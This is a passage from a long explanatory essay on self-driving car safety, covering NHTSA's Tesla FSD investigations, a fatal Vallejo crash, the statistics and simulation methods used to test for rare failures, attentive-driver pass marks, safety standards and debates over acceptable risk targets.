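People can also override software that might have done better. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driver assistance (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) adds that NHTSA is also investigating. Designers can't just remove the override, because drivers need it when the car brakes for no reason.

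### The federal investigations

NHTSA's two main inquiries into FSD are at different stages. NHTSA opened the one on visibility in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The document that opened it (NHTSA, 2026) focuses on whether the software detects poor visibility and warns the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

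In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise poor visibility, warn the driver and hand over control. Those intervals would show whether a typical driver could have responded. A more basic problem raised in the letter is that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Tesla may also have missed other crashes, because limitations in its data prevented it from identifying them consistently.

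NHTSA opened the inquiry into traffic violations in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation. That December, its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Neither investigation has yet established a defect.

### The death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the California Highway Patrol's account of the dashcam video. The car braked and steered left, but its right front struck the man as he crossed from the right shoulder towards the centre divide. At least one other vehicle then hit him and left the scene.

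The Tesla's 26-year-old driver stayed, handed over the video and told officers that FSD was on. IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), a Chinese report of 5 November, points out that this claim rests mainly on his statement. Some headlines nevertheless treat it as a fact. The Highway Patrol had not published any check of the car's data or decided who was at fault. The video does not show whether the software or the driver braked and steered. Officers did not cite the driver at the scene, but prosecutors could still bring charges if the investigation finds him responsible.

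The speed at impact is also unclear. Barmann reports that the car hit the man at 70 mph, but if the brakes had already taken effect, that was probably its speed before braking. A car travelling at 70 mph takes about 86 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. Without braking, it covers 83 metres in the roughly 2.6 seconds that someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes to cross a 3.7-metre lane. If the man walked at that pace and crossed one lane before reaching the Tesla's, the car could have stopped or nearly stopped only by reacting almost as soon as he left the shoulder. If he crossed two, it had much more time. The public accounts don't include how many lanes he crossed or when the car first detected him.

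The crash may not belong in NHTSA's visibility investigation, even though it happened at night. The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary darkness, which headlights can deal with. To determine which safeguard failed, investigators need the car's record of when FSD was on, when it detected the man, and whether the first braking command came from the software or the pedal.

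## Testing for rare failures before release

A company needs to know how its planner and safeguards work together before passengers rely on them. It can measure faults that appear every few thousand miles by driving the cars on public roads with a safety driver and counting the failures. But fatal errors may be hundreds of millions of miles apart, and no test fleet can drive far enough to measure them.

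### How much a clean record proves

If a car causes F deaths per mile on average, the formula for decision reliability gives it a probability of e^(−nF) of getting through n miles without one. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−nF) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives nF = 2.996, and therefore

F ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company whose cars have driven a million miles without an injury can say with 95% confidence only that their injury rate is below three per million miles.

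Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

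Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. If their death rate were half that of human drivers, the test would take about 1.1 billion miles by the same formula. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered more than 200 million miles, but they did so after release.

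Road testing is more useful for measuring less serious harm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving vehicles match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

The bound is also loose when there has been one failure. The probability of seeing at most one event when x are expected is e^(−x)(1 + x), which falls to 5% at x = 4.74. Cruise reported one left-turn crash of the kind it recalled in 123,560 driverless turns, so the true rate could have been as high as 4.74/123,560, or about one in 26,000. (The figure of one in 22,000 given earlier is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

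### What an update does to the record

Cruise made all of those turns before it released the corrected software. To show from driving alone that the new version failed less than once in 123,560 turns, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 more turns without a failure.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too strict, since most of the software may be unchanged. But counting them all assumes that the update did no harm, and one update to Cruise's software introduced a fault that caused a bus crash ten weeks later. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence engineers already had. They have some confidence at the start, because nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions. But their confidence after safe driving still depends heavily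 on how confident they were before it.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a release contains a fault that raises the average injury rate from one every 10 million miles to one every 500,000. After a million miles with no injury, the probability of the fault falls to 1.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 13%. Now they install an update that has a 5% chance of introducing a similar fault. The probability that the car has such a fault rises from 1.6% to about 6.5%, which reverses more than half of the reduction from the million miles of driving. Testing the update off the road first would lower that 5%. (The numbers in this example and those below are illustrative.)

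### Replaying recorded drives

The cheapest way to test for rare failures before release is to run the new software on recorded drives. Zoox, for example, could replay the approach to the Las Vegas driveway for every later release and check that the planner now brakes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's engineers also alter the recorded positions or speeds of other road users, which can make a mild encounter urgent.

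Recorded road users don't react to the car, however, so once the new software does something the old software didn't, the rest of the recording becomes less reliable. Suppose a motorcyclist was following 10 metres behind and the new version brakes harder than the old one. The recorded motorcyclist keeps riding at the old speed and hits the back of the car, although a real one would at least have braked. Testers who count that collision may record a failure that wouldn't happen on the road, but if they ignore all such collisions, they may miss a real failure.

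Waymo's collision avoidance tests exclude purely rear impacts from the collision count, though not from the count of serious injuries. The tests also don't estimate the risk that a hard stop or swerve creates for people outside the original conflict. Zoox's two motorcycle crashes were roughly of this kind, so a company needs a separate test for unnecessary braking.

### Building scenarios

A simulator can also create situations that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo starts with a structured description of each conflict, covering who is involved, where they start and finish, the traffic controls and the manoeuvre. Engineers remove combinations of these features that can't occur in the conditions the vehicle is designed for or can't lead to a conflict. They check the rest against police crash records, recordings of human near-crashes and incidents from Waymo's own road tests. They also vary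 factors such as slopes, low sun and objects that block the view.

Testing every combination of scenario features would take too long. Ten features with ten possible values each give 10 billion scenarios, which would take 116 days to test at a thousand a second. Waymo wants results within several weeks of choosing a software version, so it tests representative cases from many kinds of conflict instead.

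Simplifying a scenario can also change its difficulty. A real driver may drift towards the next lane, hesitate and then cut in, but a scenario defined only by a starting gap and a sideways speed reduces this to one smooth movement. To check for this, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes running the same driver model on the recorded event and its simplified version and comparing the results.

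Passing a scenario test doesn't show how often a vehicle will crash. Waymo's scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on the road, and Kusano and colleagues don't use them to estimate a crash rate. A software version that fails 1% of the scenarios could be excellent if those situations are very rare on the road, or dangerous if they are common.

### Injecting perception errors

Many simulators give the planner the exact position of every road user, which makes any planner look better than it is. Volvo did this when it simulated its emergency braking in the Tempe crash. Simulating the raw output of each camera and lidar is more realistic but slow. A perception error model is a faster compromise. It takes the true scene, adds the kinds of mistakes the car's perception software makes, and passes the result to the planner.

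Engineers can build the model by comparing what the software detected in recordings with what was there. The modeled errors should depend on distance, the size and type of object, and what is blocking the view. They should also persist over time.

Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and processes ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her for a full second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. But if she is partly behind a lamp post, one miss makes another likely. If the chance of missing her is 90% after each miss, the probability of missing her in ten frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%. The average miss rate is 10% in both cases, but a simulator with independent errors would almost never test the planner on a pedestrian who goes undetected for a full second.

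Engineers can also inject errors into the forecast. In the driveway case, they could give the planner a 95% probability that the other car will pull out, then have that car stop instead. This tests whether the planner and its safeguards can handle an overconfident prediction, even if the current predictor seldom makes one. But engineers can only inject errors that somebody has thought of or recorded. If Uber had fitted an error model to daytime drives, it might not have included the repeated changes in how the software labeled a woman at night.

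### Searching for failures

Random simulation wastes most of its time on uneventful driving. A search algorithm instead repeatedly adjusts the other road users' behaviour, based on how close the car came to crashing. If the algorithm is scored only on causing crashes, it soon finds absurd ones, such as a lorry that swerves across three lanes and hits the robotaxi. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely behaviour that still causes a failure.

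A search shows that a failure exists, but not how often it will happen. Importance sampling solves that problem by making dangerous events common in the test and then correcting for the exaggeration. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives the correction as a likelihood ratio. If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, every crash in that situation counts as

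w = p(x)/q(x),

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 1,000, and the robotaxi hits the car in 10% of those cases. The crash rate is then one in 10,000, so ordinary simulation needs about a million runs to produce 100 crashes. If the simulated driver instead brakes hard in half of all runs, 2,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra hard braking, each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, which is still one in 10,000 but takes 500 times fewer runs.

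The method's estimate can be badly wrong if the car has a fault the testers didn't expect. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every 10,000 encounters in which nobody brakes hard, which doubles its true crash rate. The 2,000 runs contain only 1,000 such encounters, so there is a 90% chance that the second fault never appears and the estimate is half the true rate. If the fault causes one crash, that crash has a weight of about 2 instead of 0.002, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a company may run it only once per release.

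Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle near the one being tested should make a hostile move, and which move. Most of the surrounding vehicles drove as people normally do. Crashes are so rare that a network trained on every moment of driving learned almost nothing, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from its training. In a preliminary task, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps.

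The main simulated test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In normal traffic, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives, or once per 1.6 million miles. With the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 310 drives. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million drives in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all the experiments, the speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

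This was a large advance in 2023, but the "normal traffic" was also a simulation, built from recordings of human driving. The experiment shows that the shortcut reproduces the simulator's crash rate, but it doesn't test whether the simulator reproduces the crash rate on real roads.

More recent work has focused on that question and on the shortage of crashes to learn from. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a risk field, a running score of how dangerous a situation is, to give a learning algorithm feedback before anything collides. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that the EU project BERTHA has developed driver models intended to represent the variety of human driving, including differences in culture and personal preference.

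End-to-end models need simulated camera images because they have no separate object list where engineers could inject errors. Simulators that learn a scene from recordings can generate such images, and the experiment that smoothed VaVAM's plans used photorealistic images. But if the simulated car moves 2 metres to the left of the recorded path, its camera may capture the area behind a parked van that blocked the original camera. The recording doesn't show that area, so the simulator has to generate it. If it usually generates empty pavement, the test will contain too few hidden pedestrians.

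### Closed tracks

On a track, a car has to stop with its actual brakes and tyres, after all the delays in its computers. Waymo's team rehearses each test with only one participant moving at a time, and uses mannequins where a person would be in danger. Kusano and colleagues explain that most of Waymo's simulated scenarios began as sensor recordings from track tests. The company builds fully synthetic scenarios for situations that are too fast to stage safely or need something a track doesn't have, such as a light-rail train.

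Feng's team combined the two approaches by driving a real car among virtual vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. The car responded to the virtual vehicles as if they were real, but could "crash" into them without damage.

Track testing can't provide enough runs to measure rare failures. Even 3,000 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Track tests are more useful for checking the simulator's accuracy, which Waymo does by running the same software on the track and in simulation and comparing the outcomes.

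### When to believe a simulator

A realistic-looking simulator can still be wrong about details that affect whether a car crashes. Timing is the most obvious one, because braking even a tenth of a second late can turn a near miss into a collision. A simulator that omits that much computing delay will therefore count some collisions as successes. In one Waymo study, engineers gave every part of the software a delay as long as in its slowest 5% of runs. This was deliberately pessimistic, because all the parts are unlikely to be slow at once.

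Agreement between a simulator and track tests is most informative near the point of failure. Agreement on 30 stops that end within a metre of the obstacle is much better evidence than agreement on 30 gentle stops, because almost any simulator would get the gentle stops right. Even after 30 close stops, by the rule of three, the simulator and the track could disagree in up to 10% of similar cases.

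Simulated people are harder to validate than simulated brakes. If a simulated pedestrian always notices the robotaxi and waits, the test will miss a failure, because the car can pass her at any speed without hitting her. A replayed pedestrian, who repeats her recorded movements whatever the car does, can produce a false failure. If the new software stops the car a few metres before the old software did, she may walk into the side of the stationary car. Engineers who try to fix this false failure may make the car brake earlier and harder, which increases the risk to whoever is behind it.

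More runs reduce the random error in an estimated crash rate, but neither more runs nor importance sampling corrects a wrong probability in the simulator. Suppose 2% of people at a particular bus stop step out without looking, but the simulator uses 0.2%. For runs where someone does this, p(x) is ten times too low, so the importance weights are too, and the estimated rate of the resulting crashes is a tenth of the real one.

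Learned models of human drivers don't automatically solve the problem. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test in which researchers trained a driver model on each of 3,279 lane changes by human drivers and then put it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. Newer models may do much better, but they should be tested this way too, because a simulated driver should be able to get through ordinary traffic before it is used to evaluate a robotaxi.

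### An attentive driver as the pass mark

A crash in a simulator doesn't always count against the software, because some crashes may be impossible for any driver to avoid, such as when a speeding car runs a red light from behind a lorry. A reference driver model sets the pass mark by calculating what an attentive human would have done in the same scenario.

Waymo's model of an attentive driver, to which it compared its car in the Santa Monica collision, is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly the surprise develops. If the car ahead brakes abruptly, the modelled driver reacts quickly, but if the danger builds up slowly, the reaction takes longer. In its simplest form,

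response time = b + m × (time the surprise takes to develop),

where Waymo estimates b and m from recordings of people who were watching the road. With b at 0.5 seconds and m at 0.5, a surprise that takes 0.4 seconds to develop gets a response in 0.7 seconds, and one that takes 2 seconds gets a response in 1.5. Lowering b makes the test harder to pass, and Waymo sets it lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

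The modelled driver can brake, or brake while swerving left or right, and Waymo uses whichever gives the best result. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the modelled driver within each group of related scenarios, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, though it may do worse in an individual scenario. Waymo also checks that a driver who is slightly slower to react would do measurably worse in the scenarios, since almost any driver would pass a test full of easy or impossible cases.

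*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, applied the NIEON model to fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The study was first released in 2022 and published by SAE International in 2026. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, and the researchers then put the Waymo software in place of drivers who had been responding to someone else's mistake. Of 36 such cases in which a crash was potentially avoidable, 16 required an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo avoided 12 of those 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

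The difference in collisions comes from only two cases, so it could easily be luck. The injury result is more convincing, because Waymo's risk was lower in all six cases where the model crashed. All six involved someone turning left across the car's path, and Waymo did better mainly because it reacted earlier. But Waymo ran the test itself, using its own software, simulator and comparison model. The software is several years old, so the result is only indirect evidence about the cars on the road in 2026.

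### The driver in the UN regulation

UN Regulation 157 requires the lane-keeping systems it covers to avoid collisions that a "competent and careful" human driver could prevent. It offers two models of that driver for cases such as another car cutting in.

| Model | When it responds to a car cutting in | Hardest braking | Can it steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's NIEON | After a delay that depends on how fast the conflict develops | 8.3 m/s² | Yes |
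| UN, simple | 1.15 seconds after the other car moves 0.375 m off the centre of its lane, if a collision is then less than 2 seconds away | 7.6 m/s² | No |
| UN, fuzzy logic | As soon as the predicted paths suggest a conflict, gently at first | 6 m/s² | No |

The simple model uses the same delay however fast the other car moves sideways. When the delay ends, a car of ordinary width moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second has just about reached the lane marking, while one moving at 1.5 metres per second is more than a metre into the next lane.

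*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the human's braking from the recording and had each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

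The simple model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, with a median delay of half a second across all 34. It crashed in three events. The fuzzy-logic model had no crashes but braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. The sample excludes distracted drivers and those who steered to avoid a crash, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were probably no more careful than average, which makes the simple model's late braking look worse.

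A driver model that brakes too late will class some crashes as unpreventable that an ordinary driver would have avoided, so a dangerous system could pass. A model that brakes too early may fail a system for a crash that no human could have prevented. That is the safer mistake for a regulator, unless manufacturers respond by building cars that brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts within its lane. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) likewise found that the estimated share of preventable collisions depends strongly on the driver model, so a company's pass rate means little unless the model is public.

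### Caution before the conflict

A careful human often slows down before there is anything to respond to, but NIEON starts at whatever speed the Waymo was travelling, as it apparently did in the Santa Monica comparison. In one of the Chandler cases, NIEON's risk of serious injury was higher than in the original fatal crash. The human driver had been slightly below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the Waymo's speed, which was the limit.

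Under this pass mark, a robotaxi that hits a child can score better than one that stops in time, because each is compared with a modelled human driver who starts from the same speed. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead. The robotaxi starts braking after 0.3 seconds and the modelled human after 0.6, and both brake at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 mph, the robotaxi hits the child at 17 mph and the human hits her at 23 mph, so the robotaxi beats the human. At 15 mph, both stop in time, so the robotaxi only ties.

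Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their results show why it matters. Earlier caution alone, such as keeping to the speed limit and slowing for a car that was edging out, prevented 20 of the 36 crashes, more than all the emergency manoeuvres combined. This is good evidence that Waymo's ordinary driving is safer than that of the people in those crashes, many of whom police had reported as impaired. The study didn't model a careful driver, so it doesn't show that the software is as cautious as one.

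In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly criticise simulated testing in general for focusing too much on avoiding collisions. They propose scoring how well the car drives throughout a scenario. In Santa Monica, the score would take into account the car's speed before the child came into view.

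## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A test programme gives a company scenario scores, simulated crash rates, track results and a list of known faults, but no single figure for the remaining risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, concedes that nobody can yet combine every source of harm into one number. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough to put passengers in the car.

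### A wrong forecast without a fault

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. At the strictest rating, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, or about 2.5 billion miles at 25 mph.

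ISO 26262 covers wrong forecasts caused by malfunctions, such as a damaged memory chip that turns a 5% probability into 95%, or a bug that makes the software depart from its specification. But the trained network could also wrongly give a 95% chance that the car in the driveway will pull out, even when every chip and line of code works as specified. That error falls under a second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation.

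ISO 21448 attributes such harm to a weakness in the system and a condition that triggers it. In the driveway case, the weakness is an overconfident predictor and the trigger is a driver who starts to pull out and then stops. The standard also covers mistakes in the specification, such as Uber's rule that only pedestrians near a crosswalk intend to cross.

| Standard | Scope | What engineers need to show in the driveway case |
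|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A fault can't corrupt the forecast unnoticed |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction, including foreseeable misuse | They have searched for situations that mislead the predictor and reduced the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning and other AI in road vehicles | The training and test data include enough drivers who start to pull out and then stop |
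| ISO/TS 5083 | A whole Level 3 or Level 4 system, from design to use | The car stays safe when the forecast is wrong |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without supervision | The complete argument holds up, including against known doubts |

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) identifies avoiding unreasonable risk as the principle that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 share. None of the five standards limits how often a forecast may be wrong. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, whose scope matches that of ISO/TS 5083, exempts systems that were already operating or in development when it was published, which include most robotaxis now on the road.

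The older standards also assume that a person is in charge. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the industry's terms carry over assumptions from human-supervised driving and focus on known hazards. Engineers can't lower a hazard's rating for a robotaxi on the grounds that a driver would probably brake, because there is no driver.

### A safety case for the driveway

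A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A full one covers thousands of claims, but a case for a single hazard has the same parts. (The numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

The claim is that, on streets with limits of up to 45 mph, wrong forecasts about cars pulling out will cause no more than 0.01 serious injuries per million miles. The argument is that four things must happen before anyone suffers such an injury, so engineers can multiply their rates:

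| Step | Rate | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car noses out ahead | 0.1 per mile | Counts from the fleet's logs | The next city may have more driveways |
| The forecast is dangerously wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 30 such errors in 30,000 recorded encounters | The newest update changed the predictor |
| The safeguards fail to prevent a collision | 1 in 100 | 10 collisions in 1,000 simulated encounters | The simulator gave the safeguards perfect positions |
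| The collision seriously injures someone | 1 in 100 | Records of similar crashes | The error may occur mainly at high speed |

The risk budget is therefore

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001 per mile,

or 0.01 serious injuries per million miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would cause about one a year.

The third rate is the weakest part of the argument. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one applies to the cases that got through the previous step, and engineers may have measured the safeguards on ordinary encounters rather than on those where the forecast was wrong. A hedge that hides most of another car, for example, could cause the predictor to misjudge the car's movement and also keep the emergency braking from detecting its bumper. If the safeguards fail in 20% of the encounters where the forecast is wrong, the estimate rises twentyfold to 0.2 serious injuries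 per million miles, or about 21 a year.

To find out which figure is right, engineers need to test the safeguards on wrong forecasts. At the assumed rates, a dangerous forecast occurs once every 10,000 miles. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300 such forecasts in a row without a safeguard failure, or about 3 million miles of driving, to show that the safeguards fail less than 1% of the time. Replaying recorded forecast errors is faster, but the replay needs to start from the raw sensor data so that whatever misled the predictor can also mislead the safeguards.

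A similar dependence can affect the fourth rate. Zoox's driveway fault mattered only above 40 mph, where collisions are worse than average. If the person ahead is a pedestrian and the car hits them at 25 mph, the chance of serious or fatal injury is about 33% instead of 1%, which would raise the original budget to 0.33 per million miles.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine a claim. They can answer it with more evidence, change the car, or narrow the claim. After the Las Vegas crash, Zoox narrowed its claim by restarting service only in lower-speed areas. If none of these is possible, the doubt stays in the safety case, and whoever approves the release has to decide whether to accept it.

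Uncertainties in the rates also multiply. If each of the last three rates could be three times too low, the true risk could be 27 times the estimate, though all three are unlikely to be that wrong at once. A budget like this is more useful for finding the step that matters most than for predicting how many people will be hurt.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company uses to judge each new release. One is the collision avoidance test, which compares the system with a model of an attentive driver. For another, Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with the number for human drivers. Engineers base the prediction on collisions and near misses in earlier driving, and on simulations of how those events could have turned out.

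Reviewers look separately at pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, and at situations that could cause severe injury. They also track how often engineers discover new situations of that kind, because frequent discoveries suggest that many more remain. A criterion on "impeded progress" limits unnecessary stops and slow driving, so a release can't pass just by being overly cautious. The other seven criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, traffic rules, software bugs, management of known risks, and monitoring on the road.

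The expert responsible for each method reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that narrowly misses. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments.

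The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allow fewer miles in a city where the software has less experience. Suppose the board is unsure whether the safeguards in the driveway case fail 1% or 20% of the time, and caps the first stage at 100,000 miles. About ten dangerous forecasts will occur. If the failure rate is 20%, the chance of at least one collision, which would alert the engineers, is 86%, but the expected number of serious injuries is only 0.02. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of a collision is about 10%. The cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval, but the release still exposes people on the street to risk to learn the failure rate, which a replay might have shown first.

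Waymo's criteria are sensible, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are or whether the results were good enough. The paper gives no targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The team that writes Waymo's safety case is independent of the people who run the tests, but its reviewers include the owners of the test methods. The extra reviewer who guards against bias also works inside the company.

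### Four possible targets

The most familiar target is to be safer than the average human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a positive risk balance and warns against using a national death rate as the comparison, because risk varies with the roads, the weather and the people nearby. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. A robotaxi that stayed on the safest roads could therefore look safer than the average driver without driving any better.

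People also disagree about how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite a proposal to deploy the cars once they are 10% safer, and a survey-based study in which being four to five times as safe was only tolerable and being a hundred times as safe was broadly acceptable.

A stricter target is to match a careful and competent driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If all drivers together injure one person per million miles and careful ones injure 0.5, a robotaxi that injures 0.7 is safer than average but more dangerous than a careful driver. Crash statistics don't separate out careful drivers, so a company has to use a reference driver model or define the careful behaviour it expects. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows either approach or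 a mixture, and doesn't presume that any of these is better.

Standards and regulations usually define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". This definition works well for a specific hazard, because engineers can ask whether they could reduce it further at a reasonable cost. But it sets no numerical limit, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is reasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules both define safety this way and then use human driving as the baseline.

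The fourth target is that no group of road users should be worse off, which a European Commission ethics report recommended in 2020. A car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians would fail it. But the result depends on which groups analysts compare. If they test 20 groups whose risk hasn't changed, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off. A small group, such as wheelchair users, could face a real increase that takes years to detect. Regulators should therefore choose the groups in advance and examine individual incidents as well as rates.

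### Koopman's objections to the average

Philip Koopman, whose timeline of the Cruise dragging appeared earlier, is the best-known critic of relying on average risk. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that hardly anyone would call it acceptable, so the total number of deaths can't be all that matters. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots", and his more realistic examples include driving into floodwater and failing to slow down near playgrounds.

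The public would object to the cars in the example, but public anger wouldn't prove that releasing them was wrong, since they would save 30,000 lives. The imagined fleet is indefensible because its makers could stop it from speeding and running red lights. It is unreasonable to allow a known pattern of deaths that is easy to prevent, however low the overall death rate.

A self-driving car can also be safer than average because of its other equipment rather than its self-driving software. Koopman and Widen describe a new car whose automatic emergency braking makes it much safer than the older cars around it. Suppose the braking cuts injuries from 100 to 70 and the self-driving software then raises them to 90. The car is still 10% safer than the average, but people would be safer if they drove it themselves. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The fair comparison is with a human driving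 the same model of car, although that matters less if people are choosing between a robotaxi and their own old car.

Their third objection is that past averages may not predict how the next release will perform. A bad update can reach every car at once, and a power cut can disrupt hundreds of them at the same junctions. They also complained that robotaxi companies had driven only a few million miles. The companies have driven more since then, which weakens that complaint but doesn't resolve the concern about new releases and simultaneous failures.

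Koopman doesn't think "absence of unreasonable risk" solves the problem either. If every robotaxi drove like an average 18-year-old, there might be no specific defect to fix, but the roads could become more dangerous. He therefore wants a car to meet several minimum requirements, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. The car should be no riskier on average than comparable human-driven cars, drive defensively, follow road rules and safety standards, have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall, and do nothing for which a human would lose their licence. It also shouldn't shift risk onto an identifiable group or increase deaths across the transport system.

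Favarò and colleagues reply that choosing between average outcomes and behaviour in single events is a "false choice", because Waymo uses both. That answers the criticism that a company looks only at averages, and the two sides disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. But when one requirement fails, Koopman would block the release, while Waymo's board weighs all the evidence together.

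Those who favour early release reply that delay also kills people. Suppose a fleet would cut annual deaths in a region from 100 to 60 but raise cyclists' deaths from 5 to 7. Keeping it off the road for a year while engineers fix the problem with cyclists would mean 40 more deaths overall. Koopman's rule looks harsh here, but the company may have other options, such as keeping the cars off streets with many cyclists. The rule is more convincing the more quickly the company can avoid the hot spot. A reader commenting on his essay raises another difficulty with the requirement on total transport deaths. If robotaxis let people make trips they couldn't make before, society has to weigh the extra crashes against the value of those trips.

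### The law in December 2026

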